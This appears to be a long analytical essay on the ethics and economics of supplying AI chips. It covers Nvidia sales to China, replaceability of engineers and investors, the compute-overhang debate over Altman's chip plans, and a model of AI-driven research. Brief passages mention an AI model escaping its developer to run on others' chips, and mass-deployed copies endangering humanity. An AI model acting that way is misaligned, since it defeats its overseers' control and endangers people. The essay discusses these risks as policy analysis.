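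ASML has no competitor for its most advanced lithography machines. If it stopped delivering them, chip factories would keep running with the machines they already own, at least while they could get parts and repairs, but over the following years nobody could equip new factories. At the Arizona ceremony Wei blamed the shortage of wafers on ASML and two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Lam Research, for not supplying enough machines. But 聯合新聞網's *台積電董座魏哲家：沒有多餘晶圓了 幽默點名 ASML 、應材等給足設備* adds that toolmakers are short of memory and other components because AI customers have reserved so much of the supply. The memory shortage thus limits production of the machines needed to make more memory.

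When several stages of chip production are at full capacity, cutting capacity at one of them lowers output, but expanding only that stage doesn't raise it. Suppose that wafers, memory and packaging each allow 100 chips. Removing a tenth of the packaging leaves 90 chips, but adding a tenth still leaves 100, because there are no wafers or memory for the rest. A packaging company could therefore be right that its new factory will add almost nothing to AI by itself, but wrong to conclude that its existing factories make no difference.

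### Huawei and the Chinese market

Huang has argued that if Nvidia can't sell to China, Huawei will take its customers and grow stronger. This is a claim about *e*<sub>S</sub>. If refusing sales only builds up Huawei, Huawei must respond so strongly that China ends up with about as much computing power as before.

The output data don't support this for the years up to 2025, when the United States was already restricting sales of the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, which comes to roughly a million H100e, including the chips Nvidia had sold them legally. Even if Huawei had made all of them, its output over all those years would have been half of what Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. These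 also replace refused sales, but they come mostly from Nvidia's own products and don't build up Huawei.

The 250,000 or so H200s that Nvidia had made for China have about the same peak speed as H100s, so they would have increased China's stock by about a quarter. To replace them, Huawei would have to produce the equivalent of another 250,000 H100s, and having more customers doesn't help much if it lacks factories. American rules prevent TSMC from making Huawei's advanced chips, and Chinese factories can't buy ASML's best machines. In the short run, Huawei can mostly respond to extra demand by raising prices.

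Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Higher prices and guaranteed customers give Huawei money for research and a reason to build factories, and Chinese programmers who can't get Nvidia's chips will write software for Huawei's. Figures from 2025 can't show how much Huawei will produce in 2030. But the Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry whether or not Nvidia sells there, so Nvidia's absence explains only part of Huawei's growth. Refusing sales probably strengthens Huawei, but it also leaves China with less computing power for some years.

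A refusal does not necessarily reduce the world's computing power. If TSMC has no spare capacity, Nvidia can refuse a Chinese order and use that capacity to make other chips for an American buyer. That matters to someone who worries about which country is ahead, but it does very little for someone who fears that any developer could lose control of its AI.

### Whether a single order matters

The formula assumes that output changes smoothly, but chipmakers add capacity in large steps, such as a new factory. Philosophers have debated a similar problem about buying chicken. If one shopper stops, farms may raise just as many chickens, but if everyone stopped, the farms would close. Peter Singer and others replied that somebody's purchase must trigger the next large order. If every 100th chicken sold triggers an order for 100 more, a shopper who buys one has a 1 in 100 chance of causing farms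 to raise 100 more chickens. The expected effect is 100 multiplied by 1/100, or one chicken.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, answers that buyers often know they are nowhere near the point where one more purchase would raise production. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A single purchase could make him print 5,000 more, but the chance is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is close to zero. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar buffers at every stage, such as meat that a supermarket throws away, which absorb the effect of a single purchase.

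McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, reply that a shopper who knows there is a buffer still doesn't know how close the next trigger is. If a warehouse reorders when it is nearly empty, the buffer is the stock sold between two orders, and any purchase may trigger the next one. If a shop throws away the same amount every week, it will do so whether it sells one chicken more or one fewer. A purchase that doesn't trigger an order still brings the next one closer by reducing the stock. They estimate that the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay one farm's birds by a day, which amounts to about 900 chickens, and that a shopper has about a 1 in 900 chance of causing it.

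Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, estimate the effect of one purchase from the measured response of production to many. They cite an estimate that a million extra purchases lead to about 760,000 extra chickens, an average of 0.76 per purchase. A million purchases across the United States in a week come to fewer than three per supermarket, so it would be strange if the effect of buying one chicken depended greatly on what a few people were buying in other cities. They reach a similar answer even if production rises in large jumps, because a shopper who doesn't know total sales to within several million can't know where the next jump is. With a standard deviation of 10 million around annual sales of 9.6 billion, they calculate that one purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken on average.

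They accept that Budolfson is right about people with very precise information, such as an employee who knows a shop's ordering policy and monthly sales. That exception matters more for chips than for chickens, because someone who manages orders at Nvidia or TSMC may know that a cancellation will change nothing this year. An outsider has to allow for the chance that it will.

Budolfson's argument fits chips poorly in other ways. Kim reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had less than ten days' worth of memory in stock, which is a small buffer. The main buyers are also far larger than ordinary shoppers. Samsung has signed long-term agreements with ten big customers that cover 60 to 70% of its capacity, according to CNews, so each accounts for 6 or 7% on average, and Samsung will notice if one doesn't renew. SK Hynix's agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. These contracts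 make output less sensitive to what a customer does next month, but they make the decision to sign or renew much more important, because manufacturers plan factories around it.

McMullen and Halteman's account of how farms respond doesn't apply here either. Chicken farmers earn so little that a small fall in price drives the weakest ones out of business. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of about 80%. It wouldn't close anything because of a slightly lower price. Small changes in demand may therefore have little effect on output until the shortage ends. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) raises the possibility of too much capacity later on, and manufacturers with half-empty factories would care more about each lost sale.

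A start-up that gives up its order during the shortage faces a different problem, which Venkatesh (2023) calls pre-emption in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*. Its order is large enough to secure a chip, but if the start-up gives that chip up, the next customer in line will take it. The argument that a single order might trigger a larger effect doesn't help here, because a substitute buyer is nearly certain. Venkatesh compares this to a scheme that limits carbon emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits. A household that uses less energy leaves permits for someone else, and total emissions stay the same.

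Venkatesh says pre-emption is usually partial, so cutting emissions by a tonne still reduces the total, but by less than a tonne. For a chip, the elasticity formula gives the size of the reduction. He also describes clothing companies that can't treat workers better without losing orders to harsher rivals, and suggests that such cases may need a collective, political solution. AMD is in a similar position, because competitors want every wafer it might give up. But the claim that someone else would do the same work is mostly false for TSMC and ASML.

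### "Someone else will sell it"

Arms dealers have long used this defence. In 2014 Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters, and the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "rather immaterial" because the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*.

Christensen's practical objection is that knowing another supplier exists isn't enough. The seller also has to know how much that supplier can deliver, when, and at what price. If Britain sells for less than the United States, the buyer can spend the savings on more weapons. Christensen also criticises British export licences that set no limit on quantity, because a government that doesn't know how much it has allowed to be sold can't know that the sales made no difference.

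Nvidia's case for selling to China has the same gap. Huawei sells AI chips, but for the argument to hold, it would have to supply as much computing power as Nvidia, as soon and for as little money. The estimates of China's stock suggest that it couldn't do this by the end of 2025. Nvidia has a similar difficulty when it sells to a cloud company without knowing who will rent the chips, because it can't say what the renter would have done without them.

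Christensen then asks whether a seller relies on the argument. A conditional exporter sells only when the sale is unlikely to change anything, while an unconditional exporter would sell either way. A chipmaker is an unconditional exporter if it points to Huawei when it wants to sell to China but would be just as eager to sell if Huawei didn't exist. Such a company is using the argument as an excuse, though the argument may still be correct.

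Christensen argues that even a sale that gives an oppressive government no extra power can do harm, because the government's victims may reasonably take it as a sign that the seller doesn't care about them. He calls this an expressed harm. In a shorter article, *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, he points out that a government that buys weapons from one country won't buy the same ones from another, but ten countries can offer them, and each offer is a further insult to the victims.

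Christensen's argument is more convincing for tear gas than for GPUs. A protester can easily tell why riot police want tear gas, but a GPU in a data centre could be used for almost anything, so it is harder to infer from the sale what the seller thinks of anyone. The argument would apply more clearly to a company that sold servers to a police force that openly used AI to track dissidents. Christensen's argument also concerns the effect on people who learn of the sale, which is a separate question from whether a seller can be to blame for a sale that harms nobody further.

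### What one engineer changes

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who needs work and is offered a job at a chemical weapons laboratory. George opposes such weapons, but somebody else will take the job if he refuses. In Venkatesh's version, the other chemist would do equivalent work, so George's refusal changes nothing. In MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the other chemist would work with far more enthusiasm, so George would slow the weapons down by accepting. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would go against his deepest commitments.

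MacAskill uses replaceability to compare careers. A charity doctor who saves ten lives a week adds only one if her replacement would have saved nine. Likewise, an engineer makes nobody worse off by taking a petrochemical job if she causes no more emissions than her replacement would have. If she also gives away much of her salary, which her replacement probably wouldn't, some people are better off. MacAskill excludes work such as child trafficking, and he warns that people may burn out or adopt their colleagues' values and stop donating. He accepts Williams's point about integrity for someone like George, but not for people who object to a job only because they assume it does harm.

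MacAskill's argument relies on a fixed number of jobs and a queue of qualified applicants, so whether it works for chip companies depends on their labour market. If a company hires every good specialist it can find, one refusal leaves a job unfilled. If Nvidia hires a replacement from AMD, AMD then has a vacancy, and the chain continues until a company leaves a job unfilled or someone enters the field who would otherwise have done something else. The elasticity formula also applies here, with wages in place of chip prices. One engineer's refusal raises wages slightly, which attracts some new engineers and leads employers to hire slightly fewer overall.

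An estimate in days shows how much could be at stake. Suppose that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year and that a developer's computing power grows fourfold. One year of that improvement then brings its progress forward by

$$\frac{\ln 1.3}{\ln 4} \approx 0.19 \text{ years} \approx 69 \text{ days.}$$

If 100,000 engineers in chip design, manufacturing, memory and toolmaking produce this improvement between them, a year of one engineer's work brings AI forward by about 60 seconds on average. But 1% more engineers would probably produce less than 1% more progress, because the best ideas already have people working on them. If they produce half a per cent more, the figure falls to 30 seconds. If a replacement would also have done nine-tenths of the engineer's work, it falls to 3 seconds. At that rate, ten years at a chip company would bring AI forward by half a minute, about as much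 as two H100s would for OpenAI, although better chips speed up every developer.

An exceptional engineer might have a much larger effect. Someone who contributes 100 times the average, and whose replacement would have done only half as much, brings progress forward by 25 minutes per year of work, or about four hours over ten years. An engineer working at a bottleneck can also have a larger effect. If 50 packaging engineers find a way to raise the world's output of AI chips by 1%, and developers' computing power ends up 1% larger, progress comes 2.6 days sooner, or 75 minutes for each engineer. If their replacements would have achieved nine-tenths of that gain, each engineer still brings progress forward by more than seven minutes. But if memory is equally scarce, the extra packages stay empty and the effect is close to zero.

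The figure of 100,000 engineers and the replacement rates are guesses, and the estimate leaves out any feedback from AI that helps design chips. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of 100, ten years of an average engineer's work come to about 50 minutes. That small number could still matter to someone who expects AI to do enormous harm, but it means what the engineer does with the salary and experience may easily matter more than the work itself.

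80,000 Hours recommends jobs at companies such as Nvidia mainly as preparation for later work. It is much more enthusiastic about people who already understand AI hardware moving into policy, where they could advise governments, estimate how fast chips are improving, or work out how to monitor large stocks of them. In mid-2023 it estimated that between 3 and 12 people worked full-time on forecasting AI progress from hardware in order to reduce existential risk, and that 10 to 20 worked on other projects related to governing computing power. One more person would have increased the two groups combined by between 3 and 8%, whereas one more engineer among 100,000 is an increase of 0.001%.

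80,000 Hours warns that a policy job isn't automatically beneficial, because restricting access to chips could increase international tension or concentrate power. It also worries that people who take a well-paid industry job as preparation will find it hard to leave, and suggests that they save more than usual or donate everything above a set amount. The LessWrong commenter who recommended giving 1% of income to safety research made a similar suggestion. On MacAskill's argument, such a gift can matter more than the job, because another engineer would have filled the post but probably wouldn't have made the donation.

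The pledge proposed on LessWrong could achieve more than separate refusals if so many specialists in one field signed it that a company could not replace them. If a company needs 200 experts in chip packaging and can choose from 1,000, a pledge by 300 of them still leaves 700 candidates. A pledge by 850 would leave only 150, which is 50 too few. Organisers would therefore do better to recruit from a small, scarce specialism than from software developers in general.

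### Buying and selling shares

Nvidia gets no money when investors trade its shares with one another, so these trades affect the company only through its share price. A lower price reduces the money it can raise by issuing new shares and the value of the shares it gives employees.

For a small investor, this effect is tiny. Suppose someone sells $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, and that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers their price by 1%. The sale lowers the price by one part in 100 million. If the company then raised $10 billion by issuing new shares, it would receive $100 less. If other investors noticed that the shares were slightly underpriced and bought them, the company would lose even less.

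Share prices may matter little to a company that can pay for its own factories. By late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year, a far larger fall than any group of ethical investors could cause. Yet Ganglani reports that the company planned to increase its spending on production capacity from about 30 trillion won in 2025 to at least 40 trillion in 2026. It had earned more than twice that amount in the latest quarter alone and planned to return 100 trillion won to its shareholders, so it wasn't short of money for factories.

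But SK Hynix also postponed the stock-market listing of its American subsidiary Solidigm, and its chief executive blamed market volatility and the fall in chip shares. Low share prices can therefore delay a company that needs outside money. For the same reason, an investor who buys newly issued shares, or lends a young cloud company money for its first data centre, contributes more directly than one who buys existing Nvidia shares. Even this contribution is partly replaceable, because other investors might have provided the money, perhaps at a higher interest rate.

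If TSMC has no spare wafers, a cloud company that raises another billion dollars can outbid its competitors for chips, but the world's output won't rise until somebody uses the revenue from higher prices to build a new factory. Investors who finance factories and machines therefore add more to the eventual supply than those who finance another bidder.

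## Whether more chips raise or lower the risk

An investor who pays for a new memory factory probably brings powerful AI forward by a little. That does harm if the world would have used the extra time to prepare, but it may do none if the same chips help people prepare faster. Suppose a dangerous level of capability arrives after *T* years and reliable safety methods take *S* years to develop, leaving a margin of *T* − *S*. For a developer whose computing power grows fourfold a year, 1% more computing power shortens *T* by about 2.6 days. If the chips shorten *S* by only half as much, the margin shrinks by 1.3 days. If they shorten *S* by more than 2.6 days, the margin grows. Good measurements of the effect on *S* don't seem to exist, so people argue about whether the margin grows or shrinks by considering how chips might help or hurt.

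### How more chips could make AI more dangerous

The most common worry is that more chips would leave less time for research and regulation. Lovely wrote in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) that many people in AI safety expect a larger supply of computing power to bring AGI sooner and to speed up progress once it exists.

Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a feedback loop between AI progress and investment. By his rough figures, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models cost about 30 times as much to train as the one before. Investors will fund the next generation only if the last one was impressive enough, or if AI has made the next one cheaper. Cheaper chips make that funding more likely. Without it, the boom ends and human-level AI arrives in the middle of the century rather than early in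 it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that it costs $70 billion to build a gigawatt of computing capacity and run it for five years, and that $20 billion would be far more attractive, according to *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026). At the lower price, the same budget would buy 3.5 times as much capacity. For a developer whose capacity grows fourfold a year, that equals ln 3.5/ln 4 = 0.9 years of growth, or about 11 months.

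More chips also mean more running copies of existing models. A comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and that one copy runs on about 8, so the training cluster alone could run 1,250 copies. If a developer triples both a model's size and its training data, training takes nine times as much computing power, but running a copy takes only three times as much. A cluster nine times as large could therefore run 3,750 copies of the larger model. At eight chips per copy, the roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 could run two million copies. Lovely mentions a fear that enough copies of a human-level system could endanger humanity even if none of them improved itself. A model that escaped from its developer would need other people's chips to run on, so the whole world's stock matters for this danger.

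The risk of misuse depends more on the price of a chip than on the total number of chips. A larger supply lowers rental prices, which most helps customers who couldn't afford a GPU before. Most of them are students and small companies, but some may be fraudsters.

Chips also remain usable after policy changes. If a government bans large training runs in 2028, companies will still have the data centres they built before then, and many of the chips in them will have years of use left. Suppliers who regret selling those chips won't be able to take them back.

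### How more chips could make it safer

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay, reported that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Researchers studying how a model might deceive people need a model that can do it, and training one takes a great many chips. But the essay also called for safety to progress faster relative to capability, which more chips don't guarantee. A developer that devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, and keeps that share when it doubles its stock of chips, will double the computing power for everything else too. Lovely objects that cheaper computing speeds AI up without anyone necessarily understanding it better. The argument that more chips help safety is stronger for universities and independent safety groups, because a shortage prices them out before it affects OpenAI.

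Defenders need chips too. Altman said in October that models keep getting better at finding flaws in software, and that specialists haven't yet used them to check all existing code. Each check takes computing power, and a company with enough of it can fix its own flaws before an attacker finds them. But attackers can search the same programs, and they need only one unfixed flaw. Altman also said that monitoring could add protection where isolated test environments no longer contain a model. If the monitor is a model, it uses chips that could serve paying customers, and a developer short of chips will be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

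Science and medicine may also benefit. Altman put the computing cost of one mathematics problem at about $10 million, and OpenAI's total spending on mathematical research at hundreds of millions. He expects the same methods will probably work for other research. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Lovely's article argued that anyone who gives substantial weight to people now alive can reasonably favour speed.

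About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if powerful AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, a rough calculation suggests that delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive than would die in the meantime, provided the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A delay of 2.6 days would have to lower the risk by more than about 0.005 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Another participant in the discussion doubted that ordinary people would accept a 7% chance of extinction to reach immortality slightly sooner.

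A further argument is that chips are physical. A large data centre has a fixed location and a power connection, so it is easier to track than the ideas behind a better algorithm. AI Impacts points out that governments could monitor training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations much more easily than runs above 10<sup>20</sup>. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the larger run takes about 32,000 of them for three months, while one H100 can finish the smaller run in three days. But AI Impacts also expects monitoring above any fixed threshold to get harder as the world's computing power grows, because more people will own enough to cross it. Being physical makes chips convenient to regulate, but it is not a reason to make more of them.

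### The compute overhang

Some people think it is safer to build powerful AI early, while chips are scarce. They worry about a compute overhang, which AI Impacts defines as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. The argument has five steps:

1. Computing power limits what developers can build.
2. A ban, or a lack of money or ideas, keeps them from training larger models while factories go on making chips.
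3. The obstacle suddenly disappears.
4. Developers put the accumulated chips to work at once, and capability jumps to roughly where it would have been anyway.
5. The jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years, because researchers and governments get no time with the models in between.

If all this is right, developers should build the best models that today's chips allow, so that later progress can go no faster than the supply of chips grows. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz consider it plausible that the overhang is smaller now than it will be later. They add that time during the final stage of progress is worth more than time before it.

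The argument's weakest point is its assumption that AI development would jump ahead once a pause ended. AI Impacts says that after a two-year pause, developers might catch up with the old trend immediately, or they might resume at the old rate and stay two years behind. It expects something in between, partly because developers learn from each step. A training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations would go better for a team that had done one of 10<sup>27</sup> the year before. A pause also deprives developers of revenue, recruits and better AI tools.

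Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked for precedents for overhang in several hundred graphs of technical progress and found no good one. The closest was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, and it did not properly resume until 1963, when drivers could get jet engines developed for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very fast for two years, but didn't quite return to its old trend. Heninger suggests that governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, scientists suspended all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. Investors and students may also leave a field during a ban, and if AI developers buy fewer chips, chipmakers will improve them more slowly.

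A reader on the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may differ from most technologies, which have to wait for research on the technology itself. AI may instead be waiting for computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* answers that a pause would slow research, recruitment and infrastructure investment together, so a sharp jump afterwards is unlikely.

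In the same discussion, a commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last (4<sup>3</sup> = 64). That is far too high, because at the rates Epoch AI has measured, 30 to 49% a year, performance per dollar would rise only 2.2- to 3.3-fold in three years.

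The number of chips could grow much more than that. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost 18 times as large after three years. Whether it kept growing would depend on what the pause covered. A ban on all AI would ruin the market for AI chips, but a ban on only the largest training runs would let companies keep buying chips to serve customers, then switch those chips to training when the ban ended. The narrower ban is probably easier to pass, but it would leave a larger overhang.

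Whether an overhang already exists depends on whether chips already in use are counted. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes an overhang before ChatGPT's release in 2022, when factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for games. In 2026 developers have few idle chips. But since most of their computing power goes to customers and experiments, a developer could make its largest training run much larger by taking chips from both.

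### The same chips before and during a pause

Extra chips can increase or reduce an overhang, depending on when they arrive. Suppose a developer has 4 million H100e when a two-year ban begins on any training run larger than the largest so far. The developer buys 8 million more during the ban to serve customers, and so has 12 million when it ends. A supplier could deliver another 4 million, either in time for one last training run before the ban or halfway through the ban. For simplicity, assume each run uses all the developer's chips for the same length of time and algorithms don't improve.

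| Extra chips | Last run before the ban | First run after it | Jump | Normal time for that much growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times | 9.5 months |
| Before the ban | 8 million | 16 million | 2 times | 6 months |
| During the ban | 4 million | 16 million | 4 times | 12 months |

Chips that arrive before the ban make the jump in capability when it ends smaller and give safety researchers two years to study a stronger model, while chips that arrive during the ban make that jump larger. Until the ban ends, the chips that arrive during it can also run half a million more copies of existing models, at eight chips per copy.

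The early delivery is safer only if the model it makes possible is safe to study and the danger lies in the jump afterwards. If a model trained on 6 million H100e would already be dangerous, the early delivery lets it be built two years sooner, before anyone has used the ban to prepare. If the danger begins at 14 million, the developer passes that point as soon as the ban ends with either delivery, but without the extra chips it would still be short of it.

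Officials could avoid most of the jump by ending the ban gradually, as AI Impacts suggests. If they raised the limit by a factor of 1.4 every six months, the fourfold increase would take two years. Better algorithms may be a bigger problem than chips. If efficiency tripled each year throughout the ban, developers would gain another factor of nine. That estimate is probably too high, because some improvements appear only in large training runs.

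### Altman's chip plans

Altman used the overhang argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he wrote that shorter timelines seemed more likely to produce a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. On LessWrong, one reader objected that if AGI came very soon, developers would not yet have used nearly as much computing power as they could, so the overhang would be large. Another took Altman to mean that after ten years of delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop, and so could spread quickly.

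A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. That was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Altman had just posted that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres than people were planning to build, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet*.

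Lovely found the plan hard to reconcile with the essay, because it would enlarge the overhang that Altman had claimed to worry about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the plan "a very good way to make things riskier faster" and argued that nobody can multiply investment in hardware and also insist on pushing ahead for fear of an overhang. Alexander explained that some people felt betrayed because they had trusted OpenAI on the basis of the overhang argument, which holds that once AI uses all available chips, it can grow only as fast as the chip supply. That supply normally grows slowly, but spending $7 trillion on it would speed it up.

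Logan Zoellner defended Altman's plan, arguing that the investment made a slow takeoff more likely. He thought people could defend themselves better if they already had powerful but harmless AI when AGI arrived. A critic replied that not everything that brings AGI sooner can also slow the takeoff. The critic argued that a slow takeoff requires speeding up everything except the bottleneck, and that chips seem to be the bottleneck. Zoellner conceded that he might have got carried away with the idea of overhangs, and added that most of Altman's plan was aspiration or would have happened anyway.

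An engineer who works on AI accelerators made a more technical defence, arguing that developers would buy new chips designed for large transformers, with low-precision arithmetic and links suited to models of a certain size. Such chips might be unable to run a very different or much larger model. The engineer also argued that developers would notice problems as they scaled up, so progress would be continuous. The critic replied that chip factories can switch products, and that if new factories flooded the market for specialised chips, the old ones would make more general-purpose chips.

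The engineer is right that hardware limits which models run well, but this protects people only if a dangerous model differs greatly from current ones. Even OpenAI's Jalapeño chip runs other companies' language models well. If the danger comes from a larger or better-trained transformer, chips designed for transformers are well suited to running it.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one participant suggested that special chips could give OpenAI a lead and therefore more control at critical moments. Another replied that Altman seemed to want many factories around the world, whose chips would also reach OpenAI's competitors.

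The overhang argument supports using existing chips early, but not making more. Altman could reply that chips never pile up if developers use them as soon as they arrive, as in 2026. Even so, more chips would exist on the day AGI arrived, and its developer could use them to run more copies and train its successors sooner. Making more chips therefore conflicts with the argument of 2023.

OpenAI has since put more weight on a different argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company now expects AGI to come through steady improvement and wants to learn about safety from experience with current systems. That reasoning doesn't require chips to be scarce. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power this year. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus (Deutscher, 2026), more than five times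 its total capacity at the end of 2025. In October Altman described AI-controlled robots that would make chips, turbines and solar panels and then build data centres with them. In the same conversation he said that the industry can't yet be sure its safety methods will keep working as AI improves.

### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

If AI systems take over AI research, progress might speed up even if nobody makes another chip. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper of October 2026 by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, asks when that speed-up would sustain itself. He assumes a fixed number of human researchers, *L*, and a fixed stock of chips. The chips run AI researchers whose labour is worth that of *X* humans, and *X* grows as AI becomes more efficient. AI can do a share α of all research tasks, and humans have to do the rest. As long as *X*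 is large enough for humans to leave those tasks entirely to AI, research capacity is

$$R = \Big(\alpha\, a^{-\theta} + (1-\alpha)\, h^{-\theta}\Big)^{-1/\theta}, \qquad a = \frac{X}{\alpha}, \quad h = \frac{L}{1-\alpha}$$

Here *a* is the amount of work that goes into each AI task and *h* is the amount that goes into each human task. The exponent θ equals (1 − σ)/σ, where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a fairly low value, which makes θ about 0.64.

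In the formula, the effect of adding chips depends on the share of research tasks AI can do. With 100 human researchers and enough chips for the equivalent of 1,000 more, doubling the chips raises research capacity by only 11% if AI can do half the tasks, because the tasks left to humans limit the total. If AI can do nine-tenths, the increase is 83%. The same stock of hardware could therefore become much more important within a few years, without any decision by its suppliers.

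Progress will keep accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough and becomes efficient enough to do more work on the same chips. Tadepalli thinks the first condition probably holds. The evaluation group METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to humans.

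Efficiency is much closer to the limit. It has grown by about 0.92 a year on a natural-log scale, while the labour behind it has grown by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI 2<sup>1.07</sup>, or about 2.1, times as efficient. Since the next doubling requires twice as much research, a factor of 2.1 is barely enough. A fall of about 6% in the ratio would stop the acceleration. The estimates that Tadepalli compares fall on both sides of 1:

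| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly from the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, two studies | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Tadepalli drew his inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak and come from the past. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

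The size of the chip stock appears in neither condition, so in this model more chips can make an explosion faster but can't affect whether one happens. That result depends on a large omission, which Tadepalli acknowledges. Chips in the model only run AI researchers, while real researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a developer's chips allow 100 large experiments a month, ten times as many AI researchers could still run only 100, though they may choose them better.

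How much a limited supply of chips would slow AI down depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu, whose estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. With no substitution, the intelligence explosion would stall until more chips arrived, so a supplier could slow it directly by withholding them. With easy substitution, the chips already in data centres may be enough, and refusing to sell more would then come too late to prevent the explosion.

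## When the supplier of a general product shares responsibility for harm

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality of technology in a 2014 essay named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". He argued that only people have values, and that someone who studied the plans of a bridge or took a gun apart would find sizes, materials and functions, but no values. He also argued that because many people with different aims contribute to a design, nobody could say whose values the product contained. If Pitt is right, a GPU is neither good nor bad, and moral questions arise only about what people do with it.

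Pitt was arguing against Langdon Winner, whose 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* argued that the planner Robert Moses kept the bridges over Long Island's parkways low so that buses couldn't pass, which shut poor and Black New Yorkers out of the beaches. Later scholars have disputed this, partly because the parkways didn't allow buses anyway. Winner also described a tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. Nobody seems to have meant to ruin small farmers, but only large farms could afford the machine, and the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. A rack of 72 GPUs that works as a single machine favours large AI developers in a similar way, because few other customers have models big enough to need it or can pay for it.

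In 2021 Boaz Miller argued that technology can literally embody values, because a product's physical properties keep shaping what people can do long after its designers have left. A park bench with an armrest in the middle keeps people from lying down, even if the council that bought it has changed its mind about rough sleepers. That same year, Michael Klenk explained this in terms of affordances, the actions an object makes possible or easy for a particular person.

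A chip built around matrix multiplication makes some actions easier than others, but we can't determine who is to blame from either Pitt's or Winner's view of objects alone. Someone who agrees with Pitt can still blame a shopkeeper who sells bolt cutters to a man who has announced a robbery, because Pitt places moral responsibility on people, and that includes the shopkeeper. Nor does agreeing with Winner require blaming the engineers who designed the harvester.

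### What makes a helper complicit

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) proposes minimum conditions for complicity, and Katz's *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (2023) applies them to shoppers. The helper must contribute causally to someone else's wrongdoing through an act that is voluntary and not accidental. The helper must also believe, or be in a position where they reasonably should believe, that the other person is doing or planning wrong and that their own act will contribute. They don't have to want the wrong to happen. Complicity doesn't always make an act wrong overall. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid agencies that fed refugees in camps controlled by perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, where leaving might have been worse.

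To compare cases, they suggest a rough formula for how much blame a helper deserves, before counting any good the act does:

$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S)$$

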